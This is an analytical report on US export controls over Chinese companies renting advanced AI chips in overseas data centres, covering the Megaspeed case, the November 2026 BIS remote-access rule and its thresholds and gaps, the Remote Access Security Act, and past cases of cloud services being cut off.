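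Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China, and it described Megaspeed's services as permitted cloud activity. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that, to his regret, he believed smugglers were moving computers that contained Nvidia's chips. He was speaking about Nvidia's supply chain in general, so the remark is not an admission about Megaspeed. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, contrasts it with Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

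In a joint statement (2026), the Departments of Commerce and Justice confirmed the main steps of the American investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026 there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

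On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The next day, Singapore's prime minister said his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

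By December 2026, Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The US government considered it a serious diversion risk, but no court had found that it sent chips to China.

The authorities had few ways to control the chips Megaspeed already owned. Nvidia's "no sell" list and the Entity List both restrict new supplies. A data centre company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital evicted Megaspeed, but evicting a tenant does not give the landlord ownership of its servers and could make them harder to trace.

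### Would an identity check have changed anything?

According to Fudzilla, Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer. People from Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder is a professor, were present during the negotiations. Aivres, which sold the servers, and Indosat, which hosted them, therefore both knew who the final user was. They would have learned nothing new from an identity check, and US law gave them no reason to refuse INF Tech.

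Heim and Egan's scheme would not have stopped the rental either, because it covered only American providers. To prevent the deal, a government would have needed a rule against supplying Chinese companies and identity checks to enforce it. The November 2026 rule contains such a restriction, and INF Tech's cluster has about seven times the computing power that triggers it.

Tencent's case shows a different weakness. If Datasection had checked only the third party that signed the contract, it might have found an independent Japanese reseller with no Chinese owners. To identify Tencent, it would have had to ask who would log in to the chips. A provider with one customer worth $1.2 billion can easily ask that question and probably already knows the answer, but it has a strong financial reason not to record it unless the law requires it.

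Nvidia checked Megaspeed's identity, and Megaspeed passed. The Financial Times found that Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and for evidence that most of their executives and owners are not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed had grown out of 7Road's overseas business and had changed owners days before its appointment, so its documents could have been accurate and still revealed little about who was paying for the chips. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

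Other checks might have worked better. Nvidia could have asked Megaspeed, which had $5.7 million in cash, who was financing its orders. It could also have compared each shipment with the space and power available at Megaspeed's data centres, which is how US officials found the discrepancy. This comparison does not depend on anyone's nationality, but it requires visits to the data centres after the sale.

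Ownership rules can also miss companies by design. In 2025 the United States briefly extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Inspur's one-third stake in Aivres's parent would not have been enough to bring Aivres under that rule. According to Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, CBS News reported in November 2026 that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to nominally American-owned companies under Chinese control.

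These cases support part of Heim and Egan's claim about precision. Indosat and probably Datasection knew each month who was using their chips, whereas Nvidia could not account for tens of thousands of chips it had sold to Megaspeed's suppliers. But the US government did not regularly receive the providers' information, and a customer's name reveals little about its work.

### The argument for leaving rentals open

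Some American officials and companies saw advantages in letting Chinese developers rent US chips abroad. Tan suggests the government may have left the gap open partly on purpose, to watch Chinese developers, protect American sales and keep leverage for later.

The intelligence argument is strongest for American cloud companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from them about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer training a model on an American cloud might reveal something about its methods and progress. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries because the US government has less power to collect intelligence there. Indosat, Datasection and Megaspeed are foreign companies, so the largest known rentals gave the US government the least insight. It could have required reports on Chinese customers as a condition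 of chip licences, without prohibiting the rentals, but it did not.

Rentals also earn money for Nvidia and the countries that host the data centres. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and much of Southeast Asia's new capacity will serve Chinese customers. After the Tencent report, Nvidia argued that "winning the business of those clouds" was critical to American technology leadership, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. If data centre operators had to investigate every customer, they might buy fewer American chips.

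Supporters of controls answer that these data centres have few alternatives, since Huawei cannot even meet demand in China. Tan accepts this for the near term but warns about later years, because Southeast Asia's co-location market is growing much faster than the rest of the world's. Host governments would also object to American officials deciding which customers companies on their territory may serve.

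Supporters of chip sales hope to keep Chinese developers writing software for American hardware, and the same argument applies to rentals. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) quotes Nvidia using this argument to defend its work with the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it described as a way to promote an "ecosystem flywheel". The committee's chairman objected to that work on national security grounds.

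A customer that depends on a supplier can still compete with the supplier's other customers. Alibaba, for example, can use Nvidia's software for years and still take business from OpenAI. Tan reports the opposing view that rentals give Chinese developers time to catch up with American ones, perhaps at lower cost. The dependence argument therefore supports Nvidia's interests more than those of American AI developers.

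### The argument for closing them

The simplest argument for closing the gap is consistency. The United States had barred Tencent from buying Blackwell chips, but Tencent could still use them in Osaka to train the same models. BIS called its November 2026 rule a "logical extension of existing controls" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Mike Lawler, the congressman sponsoring the Remote Access Security Act, described cloud rentals as the "weakest link" in the system.

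A defender of rentals can reply that renting chips carries different risks from buying them. Tencent loses access to the Osaka chips when its contract ends, and Datasection can cut it off before then. Some military systems, such as autonomous weapons, also need chips on site, so chips rented in another country can't meet that need. This reply is persuasive only if someone is prepared to end access, and before November 2026 no general US rule required providers to cut off Chinese customers.

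Supporters also fear that rented compute will help China's armed forces. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses of models trained this way. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. This is good reason for concern, but the reports about INF Tech, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance describe commercial work, and are much stronger evidence that rentals help China train competitive models than that they help its military. The military could later use a competitive general-purpose model too, and the compute provider would have no part in that decision.

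Ending rentals might also strengthen the American position in trade talks. A Chinese company has less need for licensed H200s if it can rent better chips in Sydney, so the US government can demand less in return for licences. Tan notes that even the legal power to restrict rentals could be useful as a threat. But China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths after the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both sides backed down under a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defence companies need.

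### A lever that works only once

One of Tan's arguments for restraint is that the United States could cut off rentals quickly if China's AI became more threatening, but "can pull this lever only once". After a cut-off, Chinese companies would switch to their own chips and avoid depending on foreign data centres again. Cutting off rentals early would therefore give up future influence for a small immediate gain.

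The H20 episode supports this, because sales did not recover after the United States signalled that it might allow them again. Chinese officials would have even more reason to distrust a rental service that the United States had already switched off.

Supporters of controls can answer that delaying a cut-off also makes it less effective. Chinese chip production is growing, and every month of access lets developers finish models that a later cut-off cannot take back. Waiting makes most sense if officials can recognise a dangerous development in time and know how much compute they could withdraw, but in August 2026 BIS was still finding out who was renting the chips.

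The United States also probably could not have acted as quickly as the argument assumes. BIS had no general power to order Indosat or Datasection to close a customer's account. The providers controlled access, and a three-year contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars gave them a strong incentive to maintain it.

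## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to regulate rentals through its existing power over chip shipments. Under its interim final rule, a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Renting out a chip is still not an export, but whether shipping the chip requires a licence now depends on who will use it remotely.

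Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used its authority under the 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the public can comment on it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

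BIS (2026) said in its press release that it wanted to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. It added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

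### The warning of May 2025

BIS had taken a smaller step in the same direction on 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, by publishing a policy statement on IaaS providers. It warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign provider if they knew that the provider would train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the same warning to providers that already had the chips, and to US persons who helped with the training.

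The second condition narrowed the warning. INF Tech was reportedly working on finance and health, so a company selling servers for INF Tech to use in Jakarta had no obvious reason to expect a military purpose. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, went further and required exporters to list certain remote users, but only for chips sold under that rule.

The November rule applies to Chinese customers whether their work is military or commercial, so the seller no longer has to know what the compute is for, only where the customer is headquartered and roughly how much compute it will get. BIS still justifies the control by military risks, such as better weapons and cyber-espionage.

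### Who needs a licence

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies when the person shipping or transferring the chips has "knowledge" that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to the companies in question. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether people in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them.

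Whether the control applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS used the same test for chip buyers in November 2023, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, while a Japanese company with a Chinese minority shareholder generally would not. A start-up with Chinese founders and engineers would not count as Chinese either if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in Singapore.

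The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it just by renting through a reseller. Tencent reportedly dealt with Datasection through a third party. This arrangement would now need a licence if the seller of the chips knew about Tencent. If the seller did not know about Tencent's involvement and had no reason to suspect it, the seller would not have broken the rule. The older test for buyers is stricter, according to Hogan Lovells, because a company that sells chips directly to a Chinese-owned buyer can be liable even if it did not know who the owner was.

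The export regulations normally ignore small amounts of American content in a foreign-made product, under what lawyers call the de minimis rule. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule also removes this exemption for American chips built into a machine that the maker knows will go to a data centre covered by the new rule. A server maker in Taiwan therefore needs a licence in that case.

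BIS will review applications case by case, which makes its policy on rentals more lenient than its policy on sales. If Alibaba wants to buy B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS refuses by default, but if a Malaysian company wants to buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba, BIS considers the application on its merits. Heim and Egan's argument could justify this difference, because the Malaysian company could later cut Alibaba off. But the rule does not limit how many such licences BIS may grant, so its effect on China's total compute will depend on what officials approve.

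### How much compute 12 million TPP provides

The threshold is a rate limit. It equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, given a TPP of about 15,800 for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200.

Dividing the TPP by 16 converts this capacity back to operations per second, which gives 7.5 × 10¹⁷ at full speed. At 40% of full speed, a customer at the threshold can perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ over the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. The table compares this with the two rentals that journalists have traced in most detail. We count each of Datasection's B300s as a B200 and assume that Tencent uses all 15,000 chips.

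| | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in a year | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer at the threshold | 12 million | 1 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 83 million | 7 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, Osaka and Sydney | 540 million | 45 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Both rentals are well above the limit. Datasection appears to charge about $3.10 per chip-hour in Osaka, and at that price a customer reaches the limit by spending about $9 million a year. That is a small sum for a large technology company, and many start-ups could afford it.

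This is a far stricter trigger than the 10²⁶ operations that Heim and Egan proposed in 2023. A customer just below 12 million TPP would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a customer may stay just below the limit indefinitely, and algorithmic progress lets it do more with the same chips each year. If algorithmic efficiency has grown about sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a customer at the threshold could now match a 10²⁶-operation model from 2023 in under three weeks. If efficiency has only tripled each year, the customer would need nearly five months.

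BIS probably could not have used a cumulative limit in this kind of rule. Before it ships the chips, an exporter has to decide whether it needs a licence, and at that point nobody has performed any operations on them. It can estimate from the contract and the size of the building how many chips a customer will use at one time, but it cannot know how heavily the customer will use them over the next three years.

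The rule does not make clear whether the threshold of 12 million TPP applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. Suppose twenty unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 50 H100s at the same data centre. Each is far below the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million TPP. The rule's summary refers to large volumes of compute supplied to "companies", which suggests adding them up, whereas a later passage describes access for "an entity", which suggests counting each one separately. A cautious data centre operator will add them up, and may then turn away small Chinese customers to leave room under the threshold for a large one.

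### Several sites, none above the limit

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes linked facilities as ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This stops a provider from splitting one cluster between two neighbouring buildings and counting each separately.

The rule does not stop a customer from renting chips at several unrelated sites. If INF Tech divided its 2,300 B200s among seven unrelated data centres, each would hold about 329 chips, or 11.8 million TPP, and none would need a licence. Tencent would need 46 sites for 15,000 chips. Finding 46 suitable providers would be inconvenient, but a company of Tencent's size could probably find some.

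Splitting the computing among seven sites would badly slow the training of one large model, but a company can serve a finished model from seven sites almost as well as from one. The same is true of many experiments, and of the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates answers. A Chinese developer could move all this work to small foreign sites and keep its largest cluster at home for training.

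The customer could also link the sites itself. If its own software sends each user's request to whichever of the seven sites is least busy, the sites are in some sense balancing workloads, but their operators may not know of one another. The operators and the companies that sold them chips might all lack the knowledge that triggers the rule.

The rule might catch more of this if BIS received reports on Chinese customers below the threshold, such as the regional totals Heim and Egan suggested. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for public comment. It also advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A company could do this to make compliance easier or to keep each site under 12 million.

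### When a data centre changes customers

A sale control normally depends on what is expected to happen to a chip when it is sold. Section 744.24 also covers later changes, which is the most original part of the rule.

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks. In 2027 some of the banks leave, and the company offers 800 of the chips, with a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, to Alibaba. The chips do not move, but export law treats some changes in how a chip is used within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. The company must therefore get a licence before it supplies Alibaba. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original export.

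This gives BIS a legal claim over the provider for as long as the chips work. It also shifts the work of checking customers from the exporter, who may no longer be following what happens to the chips, to the operator, who knows who is logging in. But BIS will usually learn about the change only if the operator applies for a licence or somebody reports it.

### The exception for recommendation systems

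Chinese companies may rent any amount of compute for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS allows this on the grounds that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other uses. The exception should help ByteDance in particular, since it uses such systems to choose videos for TikTok.

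This is the only part of the new end-use control that depends on what a customer computes, and it will be hard to check. Providers generally say they do not monitor workloads. Without reading a customer's files, they could tell training from serving more easily than they could tell one kind of model from another. Running a recommendation system looks much like running a chatbot, and training a large recommendation system looks much like training a language model.

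A dishonest customer could rent 5,000 B200s for recommendations and use half of them for something else. The provider could ask for an explanation, limit the customer to software it recognises, or inspect the work with the customer's consent, but it would have to be willing to annoy a client that may be paying more than $100 million a year. An exception limited to a fixed number of chips would have been easier to enforce, though less convenient for companies with very large feeds.

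### New licences for five countries

The rule also contains an older kind of control, on chip sales. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

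Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in the Malaysian state of Johor, while a Malaysian company building there has to apply for a licence. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so if the American company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to Alibaba, that use still needs a licence.

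The list covers only some of the countries in the known cases. INF Tech's chips are in Indonesia, Moonshot AI reportedly used chips in Thailand, and investigators in the Megaspeed case have concentrated on Singapore and Malaysia. Tencent's far larger rental is in Japan and Australia, which are not on the list. Leaving them out makes sense if the country licences are meant to stop physical smuggling and section 744.24 is meant to control rentals. But while BIS will see every large shipment to Malaysia before it leaves, it will depend on exporters' own judgement about large shipments to Japan and Australia.

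The exemption for American companies has its own weakness, because a firm that is American-owned on paper may be under Chinese control. A smuggler who could no longer buy through a Malaysian front company would have a reason to set up an American one. That company would be subject to American courts and investigators, which is a real deterrent, but it would also face less scrutiny before each shipment.

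### Reactions in Asia and the United States

Singapore responded first and cautiously. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). A government spokesperson called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, said the government was discussing the licence rules with American officials (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026).

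Singapore has reason to be careful, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats give governments an incentive to police data centres that BIS cannot easily inspect. The rule also revives the complaint that friendly countries made about the AI Diffusion Rule, since Singapore and Brazil now face a requirement that Japan does not.

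The rule is a greater danger to local data centre operators, and to buildings planned around Chinese tenants, than to the American cloud companies investing in the region, which need no country licence for their chips. If BIS refuses most applications, these operators will lose their largest customers and may also wait months for chips to serve anyone else. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the rule could "snuff out the region's data centre boom", which seems too strong for the American companies.

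John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster expects major implications for a broad set of industries and suggests that companies raise their concerns during the comment period, directly or through trade associations. Writing as an adviser to clients, it objects to unclear aggregation, heavy checks on customers and doubtful claims about the past.

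BIS released the rule as President Trump was leaving for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The timing fits Tan's suggestion that the power to restrict rentals could be useful in trade talks. Case-by-case review makes that power more useful, because officials can approve more or fewer rentals without changing the rule. It also means security policy could loosen as part of a trade deal, as the policy on H20s did in 2025.

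### What BIS can do if a provider refuses

Providers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS has no means of switching off chips a provider already has, so its main sanction is to stop the provider from buying more.

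This should work well on a growing provider. Datasection needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips to compete with other cloud companies, and its customers will want the next generation when it arrives. BIS could also put a provider on the Entity List, which would make spare parts and replacement servers much harder to get.

A provider that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out has less to lose. If a company with a contract like Datasection's in Osaka expected to do no further business with Nvidia, it might earn more by completing the contract than by obeying BIS. It could also transfer the contract and the servers to a new company with no plans to expand. BIS could list the new company too, but the chips would keep working in the meantime.

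BIS has somewhat more power over new arrangements. A provider that begins supplying a Chinese company above the threshold without a licence breaks the export regulations, so BIS can seek penalties as well as refuse future sales. Penalties matter much less to a provider with no offices, bank accounts or managers in the United States, unless its own government helps enforce them.

The 90-day period also gives customers time to use the access they already have. If all 15,000 of Datasection's chips ran at 40% of full speed, Tencent could perform about 10²⁶ operations before the deadline. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its models that year took fewer operations than that to train. The delay makes this a slow form of suspension, since a provider could have ended the same access in a day. BIS had practical reasons for it, because providers need time to apply and other customers may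 depend on the same systems.

Licence conditions could make suspending access faster. BIS could approve a provider's application on condition that it close a named customer's account within 24 hours of a request, keep records of use, and accept inspections. A provider that refused such a request would break its licence. These conditions would also preserve the influence that Tan thinks the United States gives up by cutting off rentals completely. But they would work only with providers that apply, and a provider that expects BIS to refuse may drop its Chinese customers or hide them instead.

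### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Most outside lawyers had considered such rentals lawful. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

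Wiley's conclusion rests on the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS never withdrew them, and companies spent billions of dollars relying on them. A company has a strong complaint if it buys chips lawfully, its lawyer says it may rent them to Tencent, and BIS later treats the purchase as a violation.

BIS could argue more narrowly that a licence was already necessary when a data centre ordered chips specifically to serve one Chinese customer, as Indosat reportedly did for INF Tech. In the background to the rule, BIS writes that exporting advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters in a D:5 country already needed a licence, and one might say that the exporter had shipped the chips for that customer. BIS had also warned the industry in its May 2025 policy statement that rentals could need licences. But that statement concerned military and weapons purposes, and BIS would have had less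 need to write section 744.24 if exporting chips for a Chinese company's remote use had always needed a licence.

Whether the original export was lawful affects what BIS can do about chips already in place. If it was unlawful, General Prohibition Ten lets BIS act against the maintenance company as well as the owner. Otherwise, BIS can rely only on the new rule and the threat to future supplies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) records BIS's assurance in May 2026 that honest operators need not stop using their chips. This offers limited protection because BIS can withdraw it.

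### Services and places outside the rule

The rule's largest gap is chips in the United States. Section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, even though it refers to data centres "wherever located". It therefore does not cover sending a server from California to a data centre in Virginia. A Chinese company can still rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence, while the same rental in Osaka needs one.

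| Arrangement | Licence needed under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents 700 H100s in Osaka from a provider with no other Chinese customers | No |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Johor from an American provider | Yes |
| A Malaysian bank buys eight H100s for its own office | Yes |
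| An American provider buys 1,000 H100s for Malaysian customers in Johor | No, if the exporter files reports |
| A Chinese company pays for answers from an American company's model | No |

The American gap is less serious than it looks if the aim is to monitor Chinese developers, because US authorities can investigate a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Jakarta. It is more serious if the aim is to limit their compute, because a Chinese company that lost its capacity in Malaysia could ask an American provider for the same amount in the United States, and the provider would have to decide for itself whether to accept.

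The end-use control also leaves out some less powerful chips. It covers chips in the regulations' advanced computing categories, and the H20's TPP and density are just below the thresholds for those categories. A Chinese company could apparently rent thousands of H20s abroad, to serve models if not to train large ones, without triggering section 744.24.

The rule does not restrict the use of finished models either. A customer who pays an AI company for answers does not control the chips that produce them, and neither does a customer who downloads a model and runs it at home. When BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule, it also abolished the export category for the weights of advanced AI models, which it had created in January 2025 and never enforced. A provider may now need a licence to let a Chinese company train a model in Osaka, but section 744.24 does not prevent the company from copying the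 weights to Hangzhou afterwards.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. It would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could require a licence for remote access itself. The House text defines remote access broadly as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located somewhere else.

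Licensing remote access itself would solve some of the problems that follow from licensing the chip. BIS could require a licence for a rental in Virginia, because its control would no longer depend on an export. It could also cover chips bought years ago without having to show that anyone had transferred them or changed their use. If officials were worried about one customer, they could revoke the licence for that customer's access, and the provider would break the law by continuing to serve it. Under the November rule, by contrast, a provider with an older contract mainly risks its future chip purchases.

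However, the Act would not let American officials cut off access in Jakarta themselves. A foreign provider with no business in the United States could ignore an order about access as easily as an order about transfers, and BIS would again have to threaten the provider's supply of chips. The gain in speed would be greatest for American providers, which are already the easiest to supervise.

The law's precision would depend heavily on which cloud services it covers. A definition limited to rented computing capacity would cover INF Tech's arrangement but not ordinary online software. A broader definition could include a chatbot, a translation service or a design program, since each runs on chips that foreign users access over a network. That would reopen a question BIS settled for online software companies in 2014. BIS could avoid this by setting a minimum amount of compute, as it did in November,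 but companies would then be relying on the agency's restraint rather than the law.

The Act was still a bill when BIS issued its rule in November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The rule may make the Act seem less urgent, but BIS can abandon the rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Even the Act would not guarantee a lasting restriction, because it would give BIS the power to require licences but leave each administration to decide how to use that power.

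## Digital services that were actually cut off

A provider that rents out compute can end a customer's access in a day, and much of the case for governing rentals depends on this. No government seems to have publicly ordered a provider to cut off a developer's rented AI chips, so the best evidence comes from other digital services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. That September it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days, though that case concerned access to finished models rather than rented chips.

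| | Nayara Energy | Israeli defence ministry | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Microsoft | Microsoft | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to Americans |
| Legal basis | Microsoft's reading of EU sanctions | Microsoft's terms of service | Export licence requirement |
| Time to cut-off | 4 days after the sanctions | 50 days after a press report | Same day as the order |
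| Target | One company | Specified subscriptions of one unit | All foreign nationals |
| Others affected | None reported | Other ministry services continued | Every user of the two models |
| User's response | Hired an Indian email provider and sued | Not disclosed | One customer sued |
| How it ended | Microsoft restored services within 8 days | Microsoft announced no end date | Anthropic restored access after adding a safeguard |

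### Nayara and its two software suppliers

The European Union sanctioned the oil refiner Nayara on 18 July 2025 because it refined Russian crude and was 49% owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara employees' Outlook email and Teams messaging accounts. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, the Indian company Rediff gave the employees a new way to communicate but could not recover the emails and files on Microsoft's servers.

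Microsoft's legal reason for suspending service was debatable. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required it. The EU regulation applies to companies formed under the law of a member state, and to any business done at least partly within the EU. Microsoft is American and Nayara is in India, but Microsoft also has a large European business to protect.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services. The court notified Microsoft on 28 July and heard two days later that the services were back, as Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara withdrew its petition, so the court never decided whether the suspension was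 lawful.

The German company SAP, which supplied Nayara's accounting software, also cut off Nayara on 24 July and kept the suspension in place much longer. It withdrew updates, licence keys and expert help, but Nayara could apparently keep running the software it had already installed. Two months later, India changed its sales tax. Nayara's lawyers told the Delhi High Court that the company could no longer issue invoices because its software needed an update that SAP had blocked. SAP replied that it had not released such an update to anyone, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

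SAP was also more clearly subject to EU law. Its lawyer said its officials would be jailed in Germany if they restored the services. In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, Judge Amit Bansal (2025) declined to grant immediate relief and asked SAP for a written reply.

On 21 September 2026, the same court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore the services at once (Jha, *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*). The court found that the suspension appeared to breach the contract (Business Standard, *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services*, 2026). The order is interim, so SAP could still win the case.

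These suspensions caused Nayara trouble but did not put it out of business. It cut production in July 2025 mainly because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was running out of fuel storage. Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025) reported that by late September Nayara's operations and sales were recovering with help from the Indian government.

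### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amnesty International identifies the agency as Unit 8200 and says the system held millions of civilian calls. Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and said its standard terms of service prohibit this kind of use (Microsoft, 2025).

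In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled specific subscriptions used by part of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. This was the most precise of the suspensions, because Microsoft could end particular services for one part of a customer and leave the rest running.

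It was also the slowest. Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented its investigators from opening the ministry's files, so they relied on the company's financial records, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the press report, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

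During the 50-day delay, the unit could have copied its recordings to another provider. Smith did not say whether it had, and ending a storage subscription does not affect copies held elsewhere.

### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of it.

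At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company announced the same day that it was disabling them for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

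The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters usually concern specific trading partners, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and no earlier one had covered all foreigners everywhere. The government did not publish this letter.

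Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter's licence requirement: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and the risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The letter also treated use of a model over a network as an export, which contradicted advisory opinions BIS had issued since 2009 and still displayed on its website. BIS did not rely on this theory of network use in its November rule on rented compute.

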